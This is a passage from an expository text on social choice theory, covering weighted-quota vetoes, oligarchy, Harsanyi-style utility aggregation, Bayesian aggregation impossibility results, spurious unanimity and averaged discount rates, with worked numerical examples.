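A person has a veto if everyone else's combined weight is below the quota. Without Ana, the others have 0.6, so she has a veto at quotas of 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.8, she and Ben win whenever they agree. At 0.9, they also need Cal or Dee, so either of them can block a proposal, but the two can't pass one by themselves. *A toric approach to social choice theory* (2026) studies rules of this type, where a winning coalition needs all the voters with vetoes and a certain number of others. Such a rule can give each voter with a veto a large weight M and every other voter a weight of 1, with a quota of M times the number of vetoes plus the number of others required. With M = 4, two vetoes and one other voter required, the weights are 4, 4, 1 and 1 and the quota is 9, which are the weights and the 0.9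 quota in the example multiplied by 10.

Since there is no oligarchy at 0.9, Gibbard's theorem implies that the group's strict preferences are sometimes intransitive. This happens if Ana and Ben rank the buildings library, park, pool, Cal ranks them pool, library, park, and Dee ranks them park, pool, library. The group prefers the library to the park, because Ana, Ben and Cal together have a weight of 0.9, and the park to the pool, because Ana, Ben and Dee do too. It does not prefer the library to the pool, because only Ana and Ben do and their combined weight is 0.8.

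The group's strict preferences still can't form a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, each result would need a winning coalition behind it. Anyone in all three coalitions would have cyclic preferences, so a cycle requires winning coalitions with no common member. This is impossible here because Ana belongs to every winning coalition. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no common member, and it is infinite if someone has a veto. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states Nakamura's theorem, which implies that cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than this number.

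At a quota of 0.6, the three minimal winning coalitions in the table have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 3 and three options are enough for a cycle. Higher quotas allow more options without a cycle. If the weights add up to 1 and the quota is q, each winning coalition leaves out voters with a total weight of at most 1 − q. For k coalitions to have no common member, every voter must be left out of at least one, so k must be at least 1/(1 − q). With five equal voters and a quota of 0.8, the Nakamura number is 5, so cycles become possible at five options.

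To rule out cycles among m options whatever the weights are, a voting rule must require the winning side to have more than (m − 1)/m of the weight, which is more than 90 percent for ten options. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, call such thresholds impractically high for many votes. This threshold also gives a veto to anyone with at least 1/m of the weight.

If a group of n people has n or more options, its voting rule must either give someone a veto or allow cycles. If nobody has a veto, then for each person there is a winning coalition that excludes them. These n coalitions have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most n. Holliday and Kelley cite a broader result from Blau and Deb (1977) that also covers rules without weights or quotas. If a rule prevents cycles, satisfies independence, treats the options alike and responds positively to support, someone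 has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as people.

### Dividing power by degrees

A group could report how much support x has against y instead of declaring one better than the other. Sanver and Selçuk (2007), in *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation*, study rules that turn strict individual rankings into a number p(x, y) between 0 and 1 for each pair of options, with p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. A value of 1 means that the group prefers x in every respect, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 means that it has mixed feelings. The numbers must be transitive in the sense that if p(x, y) = 1, then p(x, z) is at least p(y, z).

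A rule of this kind satisfies weak Pareto and independence if and only if a fixed distribution of power determines the numbers. The distribution assigns every coalition a number between 0 and 1, and p(x, y) is the power of the people who prefer x. It has to meet three requirements:

- The whole group has power 1, and the powers of a coalition and of everyone outside it add up to 1.
- A coalition never loses power by gaining members.
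- A coalition with no power adds nothing to any coalition it joins.

Sanver and Selçuk call the people who have positive power alone the oligarchy. Any member can keep p(y, x) below 1 by preferring x to y. Ordinary weights that add up to 1 meet all three requirements. Under such weights, everyone with a positive weight belongs to the oligarchy, and equal weights make the rule anonymous. With weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the library in the original profile scores 0.7 against the park, because Ana and Cal prefer it, and 0.5 against the pool. The rule with weights 49, 49 and 2 and a quota of 51 breaks the third requirement, because each voter has power 0 alone but any two together have power 1.

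Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems follow as special cases. If every p(x, y) must be 0 or 1, the oligarchy can have only one member, who is Arrow's dictator, because p(x, y) would have to lie strictly between 0 and 1 whenever two members disagreed about x and y. If ½ is also allowed and stands for indifference, a coalition that contains some but not all of the oligarchs has power ½, which gives Gibbard's rule.

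The result depends on how strong a form of transitivity the group adopts. If p(x, z) must be 1 whenever p(x, y) = 1 and p(y, z) > 0, only a dictatorship is possible. If the extra requirement is instead that p(x, z) = ½ whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both ½, it only rules out coalitions with exactly half the power. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fail this test because Ana has half, but (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) pass it. Both requirements reduce to ordinary transitivity if the only values are 0, ½ and 1.

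A town that has to build something needs a further rule to act on a value of 0.7. If it picks whichever option has more than half the power in each pair, it is using weighted majority rule again, which can produce cycles. Sanver and Selçuk acknowledge that these graded preferences have no obvious connection to choices. Pairwise utilitarianism connects the two by allowing lotteries.

### Incomplete rankings and sets of weights

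Groups that use utilities can also leave options unranked. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop completeness from the group's expected utility axioms and slightly strengthen continuity. Suppose each member has ordinary expected utility preferences and the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does. Then there is a set of nonnegative weight vectors such that the group ranks p at least as high as q exactly when the weighted sum of members' expected utilities is at least as great for p as for q under every vector in the set. If p has the greater sum under one vector and q has the greater sum under another, the group doesn't rank them. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which one vector is enough.

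For example, suppose Ana and Ben agree that neither should have less than 30 percent of the weight, but can't agree on anything more precise. Their set contains all the vectors from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7). We only have to check the two ends, because the sum for any vector in between lies between the sums at the ends.

| Weights (Ana, Ben) | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 7.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
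| (0.3, 0.7) | 4.4 | 7.4 | 7 |

Both vectors rank the park above the pool, so the group does too. They differ on how the library compares with each of these, so the group leaves it unranked against both. Ben has no veto, since he prefers the pool to the park but the group prefers the park.

We can scale each vector so that its weights add up to 1, and take the set to be closed and convex, so that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Neither step changes the ranking, provided the group isn't indifferent about everything. If utilities can vary independently, a person then has a veto exactly when the set includes the vector that gives that person all the weight.

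One direction is immediate. If (1, 0) is in the set and Ana prefers x to y, this vector gives x the larger sum. The group can prefer y to x only if y's sum is at least as large under every vector, so it can't prefer y here.

For the other direction, suppose the vector that gives Ana all the weight isn't in the set. Because the set includes its boundary, there is some positive number d such that every vector gives the other people a combined weight of at least d. Under independent prospects, we can mix lotteries that matter to one person at a time to produce a change in which Ana loses a small amount ε for every unit that each of the others gains. Since Ana's weight is at most 1, the weighted sum changes by at least d − ε per unit. If ε is smaller than d, the sum rises under every vector, so the group prefers the change although Ana doesn't. In the example, d is 0.3. If Ana loses 0.2 and Ben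 gains 1, the weighted sum rises by 0.16 even under the vector that gives Ana the most weight.

A single vector with two positive weights therefore gives nobody a veto. If the group's ranking is complete, one vector represents it, and the only person who can have a veto is a dictator, who has all the weight.

An oligarchy needs a much larger set. It has to include each vector that gives all the weight to one oligarch, such as Ana or Ben, and hence every mixture of these vectors. It can't include a vector that gives weight to an outsider, because a change that helped each oligarch slightly and hurt the outsider a great deal would count as worse under that vector. So the set contains every division of the weight among the oligarchs and nothing else. The group then ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when all the oligarchs do. The oligarchs form a ruling group in which each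 member has a veto, so the two meanings of "oligarchy" coincide.

Scale invariance leads to the same rule if the group applies one set of vectors to every profile. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying his weight by 10 in every vector. This can't change the group's ranking, so the set must also contain the new vectors, rescaled to add up to 1. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, repeated multiplication gives Ben 10/11 of the weight, then 100/101, and so on. The set is closed, so it also includes the vector that gives Ben all the weight. Anyone with a positive weight in any of the vectors therefore has a veto. If utility units aren't comparable, a group that avoids the strong dictator by leaving options unranked must adopt an oligarchy.

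The members may be undecided too. Danan and colleagues represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The group's set then combines weights with a choice of utility function for each person, and the weights can't always be separated from that choice. In one example, the second of two people is undecided between two utility functions. The group gives that person a weight of ¼ with one function and ¾ with the other, and no single list of weights can describe the group's preferences.

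### Is oligarchy better than dictatorship?

Gibbard called a liberum veto oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group" and did not offer his theorem as a way out of Arrow's. A small oligarchy can ignore everyone outside it. Adding oligarchs makes the rule more equal but less able to settle anything, because a large oligarchy will rarely agree. If each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, three oligarchs agree a quarter of the time and ten agree one time in 512. For a board of 21, such as Ontario County's, the chance is less than one in a million.

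How bad this is depends on what happens when the group has no preference. If the town then keeps the status quo, one person who prefers it can impose it on everyone else. A veto is then much closer to dictatorship than one might expect when everyone has one. But the veto-holder can't impose a change, and in some settings the rule is meant to protect against change. Holliday and Kelley accept that unanimity may be reasonable for small committees that value it and can achieve it, but they reject it where conflicts are bound to arise.

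Duddy and Piggins argue that the objection applies to strong vetoes and not to every oligarchy. Under Gibbard's rule, if 99 people out of 100 prefer the park to the pool, the remaining person can reduce the group's preference to indifference. Under a proportional rule, the group prefers the park to degree 0.99. The dissenter can keep that degree from reaching 1 but can't bring it down to 0. Everyone has this weak veto, and Duddy and Piggins say that fairness arguably requires it. Their argument addresses the complaint about unequal power more fully than the one about paralysis, since the town still needs a way to turn 0.99 into a decision.

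Holliday and Kelley instead blame independence of irrelevant alternatives. In one of their examples, two voters rank three candidates a, b, c and a third ranks them b, a, c. Ranking a above b by two votes to one seems reasonable. In another, each voter orders a and b as before, but the three full rankings form the cycle in Arrow's puzzle, which puts all the candidates in the same position. A rule that treats voters and candidates alike and avoids cycles can't rank a above b here. Under independence, it can't do so in the first case either. Holliday and Kelley therefore let the size of the majority a candidate needs depend on the other preferences in the profile. Some of the resulting rules always produce a transitive ranking without giving anyone a veto.

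If rough comparisons of utility are possible, a set of weight vectors can give people some protection without a full veto. With the vectors from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), Ben can block a change that benefits Ana if his loss is more than 3/7 of her gain. If the park replaces the pool, Ana gains 6 and Ben loses 2, which is too little for him to block the change. If he lost 3, the group would leave the two options unranked, whereas under an oligarchy of Ana and Ben, a loss of 0.01 would be enough for that.

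## What happens when people hold different beliefs

In all the lotteries so far, everyone agreed on the probabilities. But many choices depend on events that have no agreed probability, such as whether a war will break out or an application will succeed. If people disagree about these probabilities as well as about what they want, Harsanyi's weighted sum can fail, even when the group and all its members have expected utility preferences.

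### Acts, states and beliefs

Suppose the town can apply for a regional grant. The town builds the library if the region approves the application and the pool if the region refuses. The town could also build the park without applying.

The two possible states are approval and refusal. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Applying gives the library in one state and the pool in the other, while the second act gives the park in both. A person's belief assigns a probability to each state. A person with subjective expected utility preferences, which Leonard Savage axiomatized in 1954, ranks acts by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by that person's probabilities. The utility of a building doesn't depend on the state.

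Ana and Ben have their original utilities for the buildings, but Ana thinks approval likely and Ben doesn't.

| | Chance of approval | Value of applying | Value of the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 10% | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 | 8 |

Both people want to apply for the grant, because each expects to get their favorite building. But with equal weights, the group's utilities are 6 for the library, 7 for the park and 5 for the pool. Applying leads to either the library or the pool, so the group prefers the park whatever it believes about the grant. This violates weak Pareto, as applied to acts.

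Other weights can avoid this conflict. If Ana has a weight of 0.9, Ben has 0.1, and the group adopts Ana's belief, applying is worth 7.56 and the park is worth 6.2. But as long as both weights are positive, some other choice causes a conflict.

### Why the weighted sum fails

We can cover every choice at once by writing each person's evaluation as a table, where each entry is the utility of a building multiplied by the probability of a state. For convenience, we set the pool's utility to zero for both people, which means subtracting 10 from all of Ben's utilities. Ana's utilities are then 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's are −8, −2 and 0.

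| | Ana, approved | Ana, refused | Ben, approved | Ben, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 8 | 2 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Park | 4.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of an act is the sum of the entries for its outcome in each state. For Ana, applying is worth 8 + 0 = 8 and the park is worth 4.8 + 1.2 = 6, as before.

In a table of this kind, the ratio between the two columns is the same in every row. Ana's entries for approval are four times her entries for refusal because she thinks approval is four times as likely. If the group has subjective expected utility preferences, its table must also be the product of one column of utilities and one row of probabilities.

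Pareto indifference adds a second requirement. Suppose the outcome in each state can also be a lottery with agreed probabilities, as in a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to acts, so the group's table must be a weighted sum of the members' tables. With weights of ½ each, the sum is:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 3.6 | −2.6 |
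| Park | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 |

The columns no longer have the same proportion in every row. We can check this by multiplying diagonally: 3.6 × (−0.3) = −1.08, but −2.6 × 2.3 = −5.98. In a product table, the two results would be equal. With weights a for Ana and b for Ben, they differ by

a × b × 28 × (0.8 − 0.1).

The 28 is calculated from the utilities as 10 × (−2) − 6 × (−8), and it would be zero if Ben's utilities were a multiple of Ana's. The last factor is the difference between their beliefs. Neither factor is zero here, so the expression is zero only if a or b is zero. Weak Pareto requires the other weight to be positive, and the person with that weight is a strong dictator.

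The argument extends to any number of people. Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that person i assigns to state s, and let p(s) and u(x) be the group's probability and utility.

1. The group's entry for option x in state s is p(s)u(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x).
2. Adding up the entries in each row gives u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x), because each person's probabilities add up to 1.
3. If we multiply the second equation by p(s) and subtract the first, we get a₁(p(s) − p₁(s))u₁(x) + … + aₙ(p(s) − pₙ(s))uₙ(x) = 0 for every x.
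4. If the utilities are affinely independent, this is possible only if every coefficient is zero. So anyone with a nonzero weight has the same belief as the group.

Several people can therefore have positive weights if they share a belief. If all the beliefs differ, only one person can.

Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about getting a banana themselves. Ana thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the region will approve the grant, and Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Ana is then indifferent between getting a banana if the grant is approved and entering a lottery that everyone agrees gives her an 80 percent chance of a banana. Ben doesn't mind which she gets, so by Pareto indifference the group is indifferent too. If Ana's banana matters to the group at all, the group must therefore put the chance of approval at 80 percent. By the same argument, the group must put it at 10 percent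 if Ben's banana matters. It can't do both, so at most one of their bananas can matter to the group.

### Dictatorship and impossibility

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied rules that form the group's belief from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that everyone shares, and that its decisions are Pareto optimal. Only dictatorial rules for beliefs meet these conditions.

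The product table gives a short argument for a similar result, with Pareto indifference in place of Pareto optimality. If the members' values are fixed and affinely independent, the group's values are fixed too, and so are the weights. If everyone then has a different belief, only one person, say Ana, can have a nonzero weight. The weights stay the same whatever the beliefs are, so the group's belief is always hers. Since the rule for beliefs ignores values, this remains true when the values change.

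In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993; journal version 1995), Mongin obtained dictators from a single profile, without assuming separate rules for beliefs and values. He worked in Savage's framework, which has no lotteries with agreed probabilities. He later gave a simpler version in Anscombe and Aumann's framework in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, using the example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, so he asks only how they rank the possible policies and tries to form his own ranking.

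Mongin's results depend on which features of the profile are independent. Beliefs are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires at least as many states as people.

| What is independent | Pareto indifference, semistrong Pareto or weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | the group has some member's belief | all members must share one belief |
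| Beliefs | the group has some member's utilities | all members must share the same utilities |
| Both | the group has one member's belief and utilities | impossible |

(Utilities count as the same here if they differ only in unit and zero point. Under Pareto indifference, the group's utilities can also be the exact reverse of a member's, and under strong Pareto some members' can be the reverse of others'.)

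Even a dictatorship fails under strong Pareto, because a strong dictatorship violates strong Pareto and a lexical dictatorship violates continuity. Mongin considers only one profile, so under the other conditions his dictator is just a member whose preferences the group shares in that profile.

### When dependence leaves room for everyone

The exceptions to Mongin's theorems arise when utilities or beliefs are not independent. The three neighbors provide an example, because their utilities for the three buildings are affinely dependent. Suppose that Ana and Cal put the chance of approval at 30 percent and Ben puts it at 10 percent. With weights of 0.5 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal, the sum of their tables, again measured from the pool, is:

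| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Park | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 |

The columns have a ratio of 3 to 2 in both rows, so this is a product table. The group has expected utility preferences, it satisfies strong Pareto, and everyone has a positive weight although Ben's belief differs from the others'. But the group's probability of approval is 60 percent, twice as high as anyone's. This can happen because there are no two lotteries over the buildings that all three neighbors rank the same way. If there were, the neighbors could all use those lotteries to bet on the grant, and Pareto would keep the group's probability within the range of their own.

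If the town can also leave the site empty, which is worth 0 to everyone, the utilities become independent and the exception disappears. Ana and Cal can still share the weight because they have the same belief, but then Ben must have none.

Another solution is to let the group's utilities depend on the state. If the group may value buildings differently in the two states, any weighted sum is acceptable, including one that gives everyone a positive weight. But the table then no longer determines the group's belief. In the earlier sum with weights of ½, the library was worth 3.6 more than the pool if the region approved the grant and 2.6 less if it refused. The 3.6 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility difference of 7.2, or a probability of 0.9 times a difference of 4. Mongin finds this unacceptable, because a theory that leaves beliefs undetermined is hardly Bayesian.

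Mongin tries a procedure by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that separates beliefs from state-dependent utilities by also using the preferences people would have if the probabilities were given. If Pareto indifference applies to both the actual and the hypothetical preferences, a limited form of dictatorship returns. If the members' utilities are affinely independent in each state of a set, the group must adopt one member's relative probabilities within that set.

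The theorem may restrict the group's beliefs about only some of the states. In Mongin's example, one vacationer cares about rock climbing and canoeing, and another cares about picnics and swimming. Their preferences are independent in good weather, but in bad weather both are indifferent between all four activities. The theorem then restricts the group's beliefs about different kinds of good weather but not about bad weather.

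### Spurious unanimity

These results all assume that the group respects any unanimous preference between acts. Ana and Ben's agreement about the grant shows why one might reject this assumption. Ana would prefer applying only if she thought the probability of approval was above 60 percent, and Ben only if he thought it was below 25 percent. They agree only because they disagree about both the buildings and the probability of approval. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

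Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, so each prefers the duel if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If each puts his own chance at 85 percent, his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If the weights on their utilities add up to 1 and each weight is more than 1/6, both outcomes are worse for the group than no duel.

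Gilboa and colleagues argue that society shouldn't count the duelists' agreement as a reason for the duel, though they don't conclude that the duel shouldn't take place. They also worry that a government might use the impossibility theorems to excuse ignoring minorities, on the grounds that it can't represent everyone's preferences. They reply that the theorems can't justify this, because one of their conditions is implausible.

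Mongin defends a similar conclusion by distinguishing values from facts. The Pareto principle treats people as the final authority, which makes sense for their values. But their factual judgments can be wrong, and others should check them against the evidence. So if the insurer can find out the experts' probabilities and utilities, he can combine the probabilities separately from the utilities and apply the Pareto principle only to the utilities.

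Mongin admits that this distinction isn't sharp, because opinions about outcomes also depend on factual beliefs. People consider a hole in the ozone layer bad because of what they believe about its effects, and a fortune is worth less to someone who expects to die tomorrow. So unanimity about outcomes could also be spurious. He still regards treating values separately as better justified than applying the Pareto condition to all acts.

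### Separate weights for utilities and beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues restrict Pareto indifference to acts that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If all members are indifferent between two such acts, so is the group. This restricted Pareto condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

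The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because acts whose outcomes have agreed probabilities work like lotteries. More surprisingly, the condition also restricts the group's beliefs about disputed events. The proof assumes that everyone's probabilities can be divided as finely as we like.

1. Suppose everyone gives event E a probability of ½. Each member is then indifferent between getting the library if E happens and the pool otherwise, and getting them the other way around. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives E a probability of ½. (If the group is indifferent between these two buildings, we can use two other outcomes.)
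2. Now suppose Ana gives both E and F a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives both 0.1. By a theorem of Lyapunov, there is an event G whose probability, for each member and for the group, is half the probability of E plus half the probability that F doesn't happen. For Ana this is 0.4 + 0.1 = ½, and for Ben it is 0.05 + 0.45 = ½. By step 1, the group gives G a probability of ½ as well. This is possible only if the group considers E and F equally likely.
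3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. Similar mixtures show that it is a weighted sum of them, and the weights add up to 1 because everyone is certain that some state will occur.

The weights for beliefs don't have to match the weights for utilities. If Ana knows the region's officials well, the group could give her 90 percent of the weight on beliefs but only half the weight on utilities. The group would then put the probability of approval at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Applying would be worth 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 5 = 5.73, so the group would still choose the park, which is worth 7.

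Averaging utilities and beliefs separately can overrule a unanimous preference because it also combines each person's utilities with the others' beliefs. With weights of ½ throughout, the group's table is the average of four product tables: Ana's utilities with her own belief, Ana's utilities with Ben's belief, Ben's utilities with Ana's belief, and Ben's utilities with his own. A weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's evaluations contains only the two tables that combine a person's utilities with their own belief.

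Restricted Pareto alone doesn't exclude dictators, or even negative weights. As with Harsanyi's theorem, positive weights require stronger versions of the condition. One person can also have all the weight on utilities while another has all the weight on beliefs. If the group has Ana's utilities and Ben's belief, Ana is a dictator over lotteries with agreed probabilities, but not over all acts. The group then values applying for the grant at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the park at 6, so it chooses the park, although both Ana and Ben would rather apply.

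Billot and Qu also obtained averaged beliefs in 2021, again for people who each have a single precise belief. Brandl's version combines averaged beliefs with relative utilitarianism.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give an example in which each person has different private information. In a simplified version, a water main runs under the town's building site in one of four places. Ana's map rules out places 2 and 3, and she thinks place 1 is three times as likely as place 4. Ben's map rules out places 1 and 3, and he thinks place 2 is three times as likely as place 4. Both therefore give place 4 a probability of 25 percent. The town has two building plans. The first works unless the main is in place 4, and the second works only if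 it is there. Ana and Ben both prefer the first plan, so under restricted Pareto (in its version for preferences) the group must prefer it too. But the two maps together show that the main is in place 4, so only the second plan would work.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) raises a related objection. Some people may be confident that Brexit harms the British economy because they think government advisers said so and were right, while others may be equally confident because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls a preference based on such a belief indirectly spurious. He therefore applies Pareto indifference only to profiles in which everyone agrees on the probability of every event. Together with continuity and a condition on how the group responds to new evidence, this leads to a group utility that is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and group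 beliefs that are a weighted geometric average of the members' beliefs. Both sets of weights may depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs.

Pivato and Tchouante instead look for events on which people with different beliefs almost have to agree. Suppose a reservoir will be somewhere between empty (0) and full (1) next summer. Ben thinks all levels are equally likely. Ana expects a high level, and gives probability x² to a level below x, for any x between 0 and 1. They disagree about whether the reservoir will be more than half full, but they give almost the same probabilities to the later decimal digits of its level.

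| Event | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Level above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| First decimal digit is even | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Second decimal digit is even | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Third decimal digit is even | 0.4995 | 0.5 |

The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Pivato and Tchouante's condition concerns sequences of acts that depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. If every member prefers one such sequence to another, and continues to as the probabilities converge, the group must not form the opposite preference. Given some technical assumptions and two lotteries that everyone strictly ranks the same way, this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights.

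It has no effect on the group's beliefs about anything else, which Pivato and Tchouante consider an advantage. Choosing weights for people's utilities is an ethical problem and forming a belief is a problem about evidence, so the best method for one may not be the best for the other. Private information also causes much less trouble. For example, learning that the reservoir will be more than half full changes Ben's belief about its level, but not his probabilities for digits far enough along in that number.

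A separate condition for beliefs applies only to acts with the same two possible outcomes, and only when everyone agrees on which outcome is better. If everyone has expected utility preferences, this condition requires the group's belief to be a weighted average of the members' beliefs but leaves the group's utilities largely unrestricted.

The conditions leave different amounts of freedom in the weights:

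| Pareto condition | Weights on utilities | The group's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed events only (Gilboa and colleagues) | any sign | weighted sum, weights of any sign |
| Agreement on all events, with conditions on evidence and continuity (Dietrich) | any sign | geometric average, no negative weights |
| Almost agreed events (Pivato and Tchouante) | none negative | unrestricted |
| Two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way (Pivato and Tchouante) | unrestricted | weighted average, no negative weights |

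None of them guarantees everyone a positive weight. They remove the conflict that forced weights to zero, but a group that wants to exclude dictators still has to add a condition to do so.

Restricting Pareto to certain beliefs is difficult in practice because it requires knowing what people believe. As the tables showed, preferences reveal beliefs only if we assume that utilities don't depend on the state. Dietrich notes that some theorists respond by being more cautious about Pareto conditions, while others give up the idea of spurious unanimity and apply Pareto to all acts.

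### People who reserve judgment

People often have no precise belief to report. Ana may only be able to say that the chance of approval is between 50 and 80 percent. In a model by Truman Bewley, such a person ranks one act at least as high as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range. If neither act meets this condition, the person leaves them unranked.

Vague beliefs make it easier to satisfy Pareto. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon. If utilities are independent, the group can give everyone a positive weight as long as at least one belief lies in everyone's range. The group's range can contain only beliefs shared by everyone with a positive weight. If Ben's range is 10 to 50 percent, he and Ana can both have weight, but the group must put the chance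 of approval at exactly 50 percent. If his range ends at 40 percent, one of them must have no weight.

Kurata and Nakamura instead consider the condition that if no member ranks x at least as high as y, perhaps because some of them reserve judgment, the group must not either. Under this condition, several people can have positive weights only if they all share a single precise belief. Otherwise, one person has all the weight on utilities, so the rule is again a dictatorship, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs.

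In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in the first state, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob in the second. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20 and 80 percent. The reform is worth 10 to Ann if that probability is 80 percent, and 10 to Bob if it is 20 percent, so neither ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform. Under the condition, the group can't do so either. But with equal weights, the reform is worth −20 to the group in both states, so the group should prefer the status quo whatever it believes. The agreement is spurious again, because Ann and Bob rely on different probabilities from the same range.

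The remedy is to apply the condition only where no one disagrees about the outcomes. Suppose Ann's range for some event is 60 to 80 percent and Bob's is 20 to 30 percent. For each pair of beliefs, one from Ann's range and one from Bob's, the group's range must contain a weighted average of the two. A single belief between 30 and 60 percent is enough, because it lies between any belief of Bob's and any belief of Ann's. The group can't adopt 80 percent as its only belief, although the 2016 paper's corresponding version of Pareto would allow it.

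Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the original condition to lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Here people reserve judgment because they are unsure of their own utilities, so each person has a set of possible utility functions. If all the functions in these sets rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the condition holds exactly when, for every choice of one function per member, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The weights can differ from one choice to another. Without conflicting beliefs, the condition no longer forces all the weight onto one person, but it still allows this, because the group's set can be the same as Ana's.

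### Preferences that are not expected utility

A shared belief is enough to preserve Harsanyi's sum only if people use that belief to calculate expected utilities. Many people are more cautious when probabilities are unclear. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) considers a broad class of preferences that includes several models of this caution. Members and the group still have expected utility preferences over lotteries with agreed probabilities. Their preferences also satisfy monotonicity, which means that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and strictly better if its outcome is also strictly better in some state.

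Zuber assumes independent prospects and proves that the group can satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone has subjective expected utility preferences and the same belief. In that case, the group ranks acts by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, computed with the shared belief.

An example with bananas shows how caution causes a conflict. Ana and Ben both think the chance of approval is between 40 and 60 percent, and each judges an act by the lowest expected utility it could have within that range. A banana is worth 1 to the person who gets it. Compare two acts:

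- Ana gets a banana if the region approves the grant, and Ben gets one if it refuses.
- Whatever the region decides, each of them has an agreed 45 percent chance of a banana.

| | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's evaluation | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Ben's evaluation | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum if approved (½ each) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum if refused (½ each) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the second act, so Pareto requires the group to prefer it. But the first act has a larger weighted sum in both states, so monotonicity requires the group to prefer the first. The conflict arises because Ana and Ben are each worried about a different state, and their worries cancel out only when combined. We can create the same conflict for any other pair of positive weights by adjusting the chances of a banana.

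Zuber notes that restricting Pareto to people with the same beliefs isn't enough here, and that one must also require agreement about the outcomes. Weak Pareto would avoid the impossibility, but it would let the group follow one person in every decision. Letting the group's utilities depend on the state helped when people with expected utility preferences had different beliefs, but it doesn't solve this problem.

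## Averaging discount rates and probability judgments

When people's beliefs differed, each person's table was a product of utilities and probabilities, but the weighted sum of the tables was not. Averaging loses other properties in the same way. If several people discount the future at different constant rates, the average of their discount functions doesn't have a constant rate. If they all consider two events independent, the average of their probabilities may imply that the events are related. Requiring the group to keep such a property can force it to adopt one person's discount function or probabilities.

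### An average of constant rates is not constant

A person's discount factor is the value of a benefit one year from now as a fraction of its value today. Suppose Ana's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and both apply the same factor again for each further year. With equal weights, the group values a benefit worth 1 today as follows:

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average | Average as a fraction of the year before |
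|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

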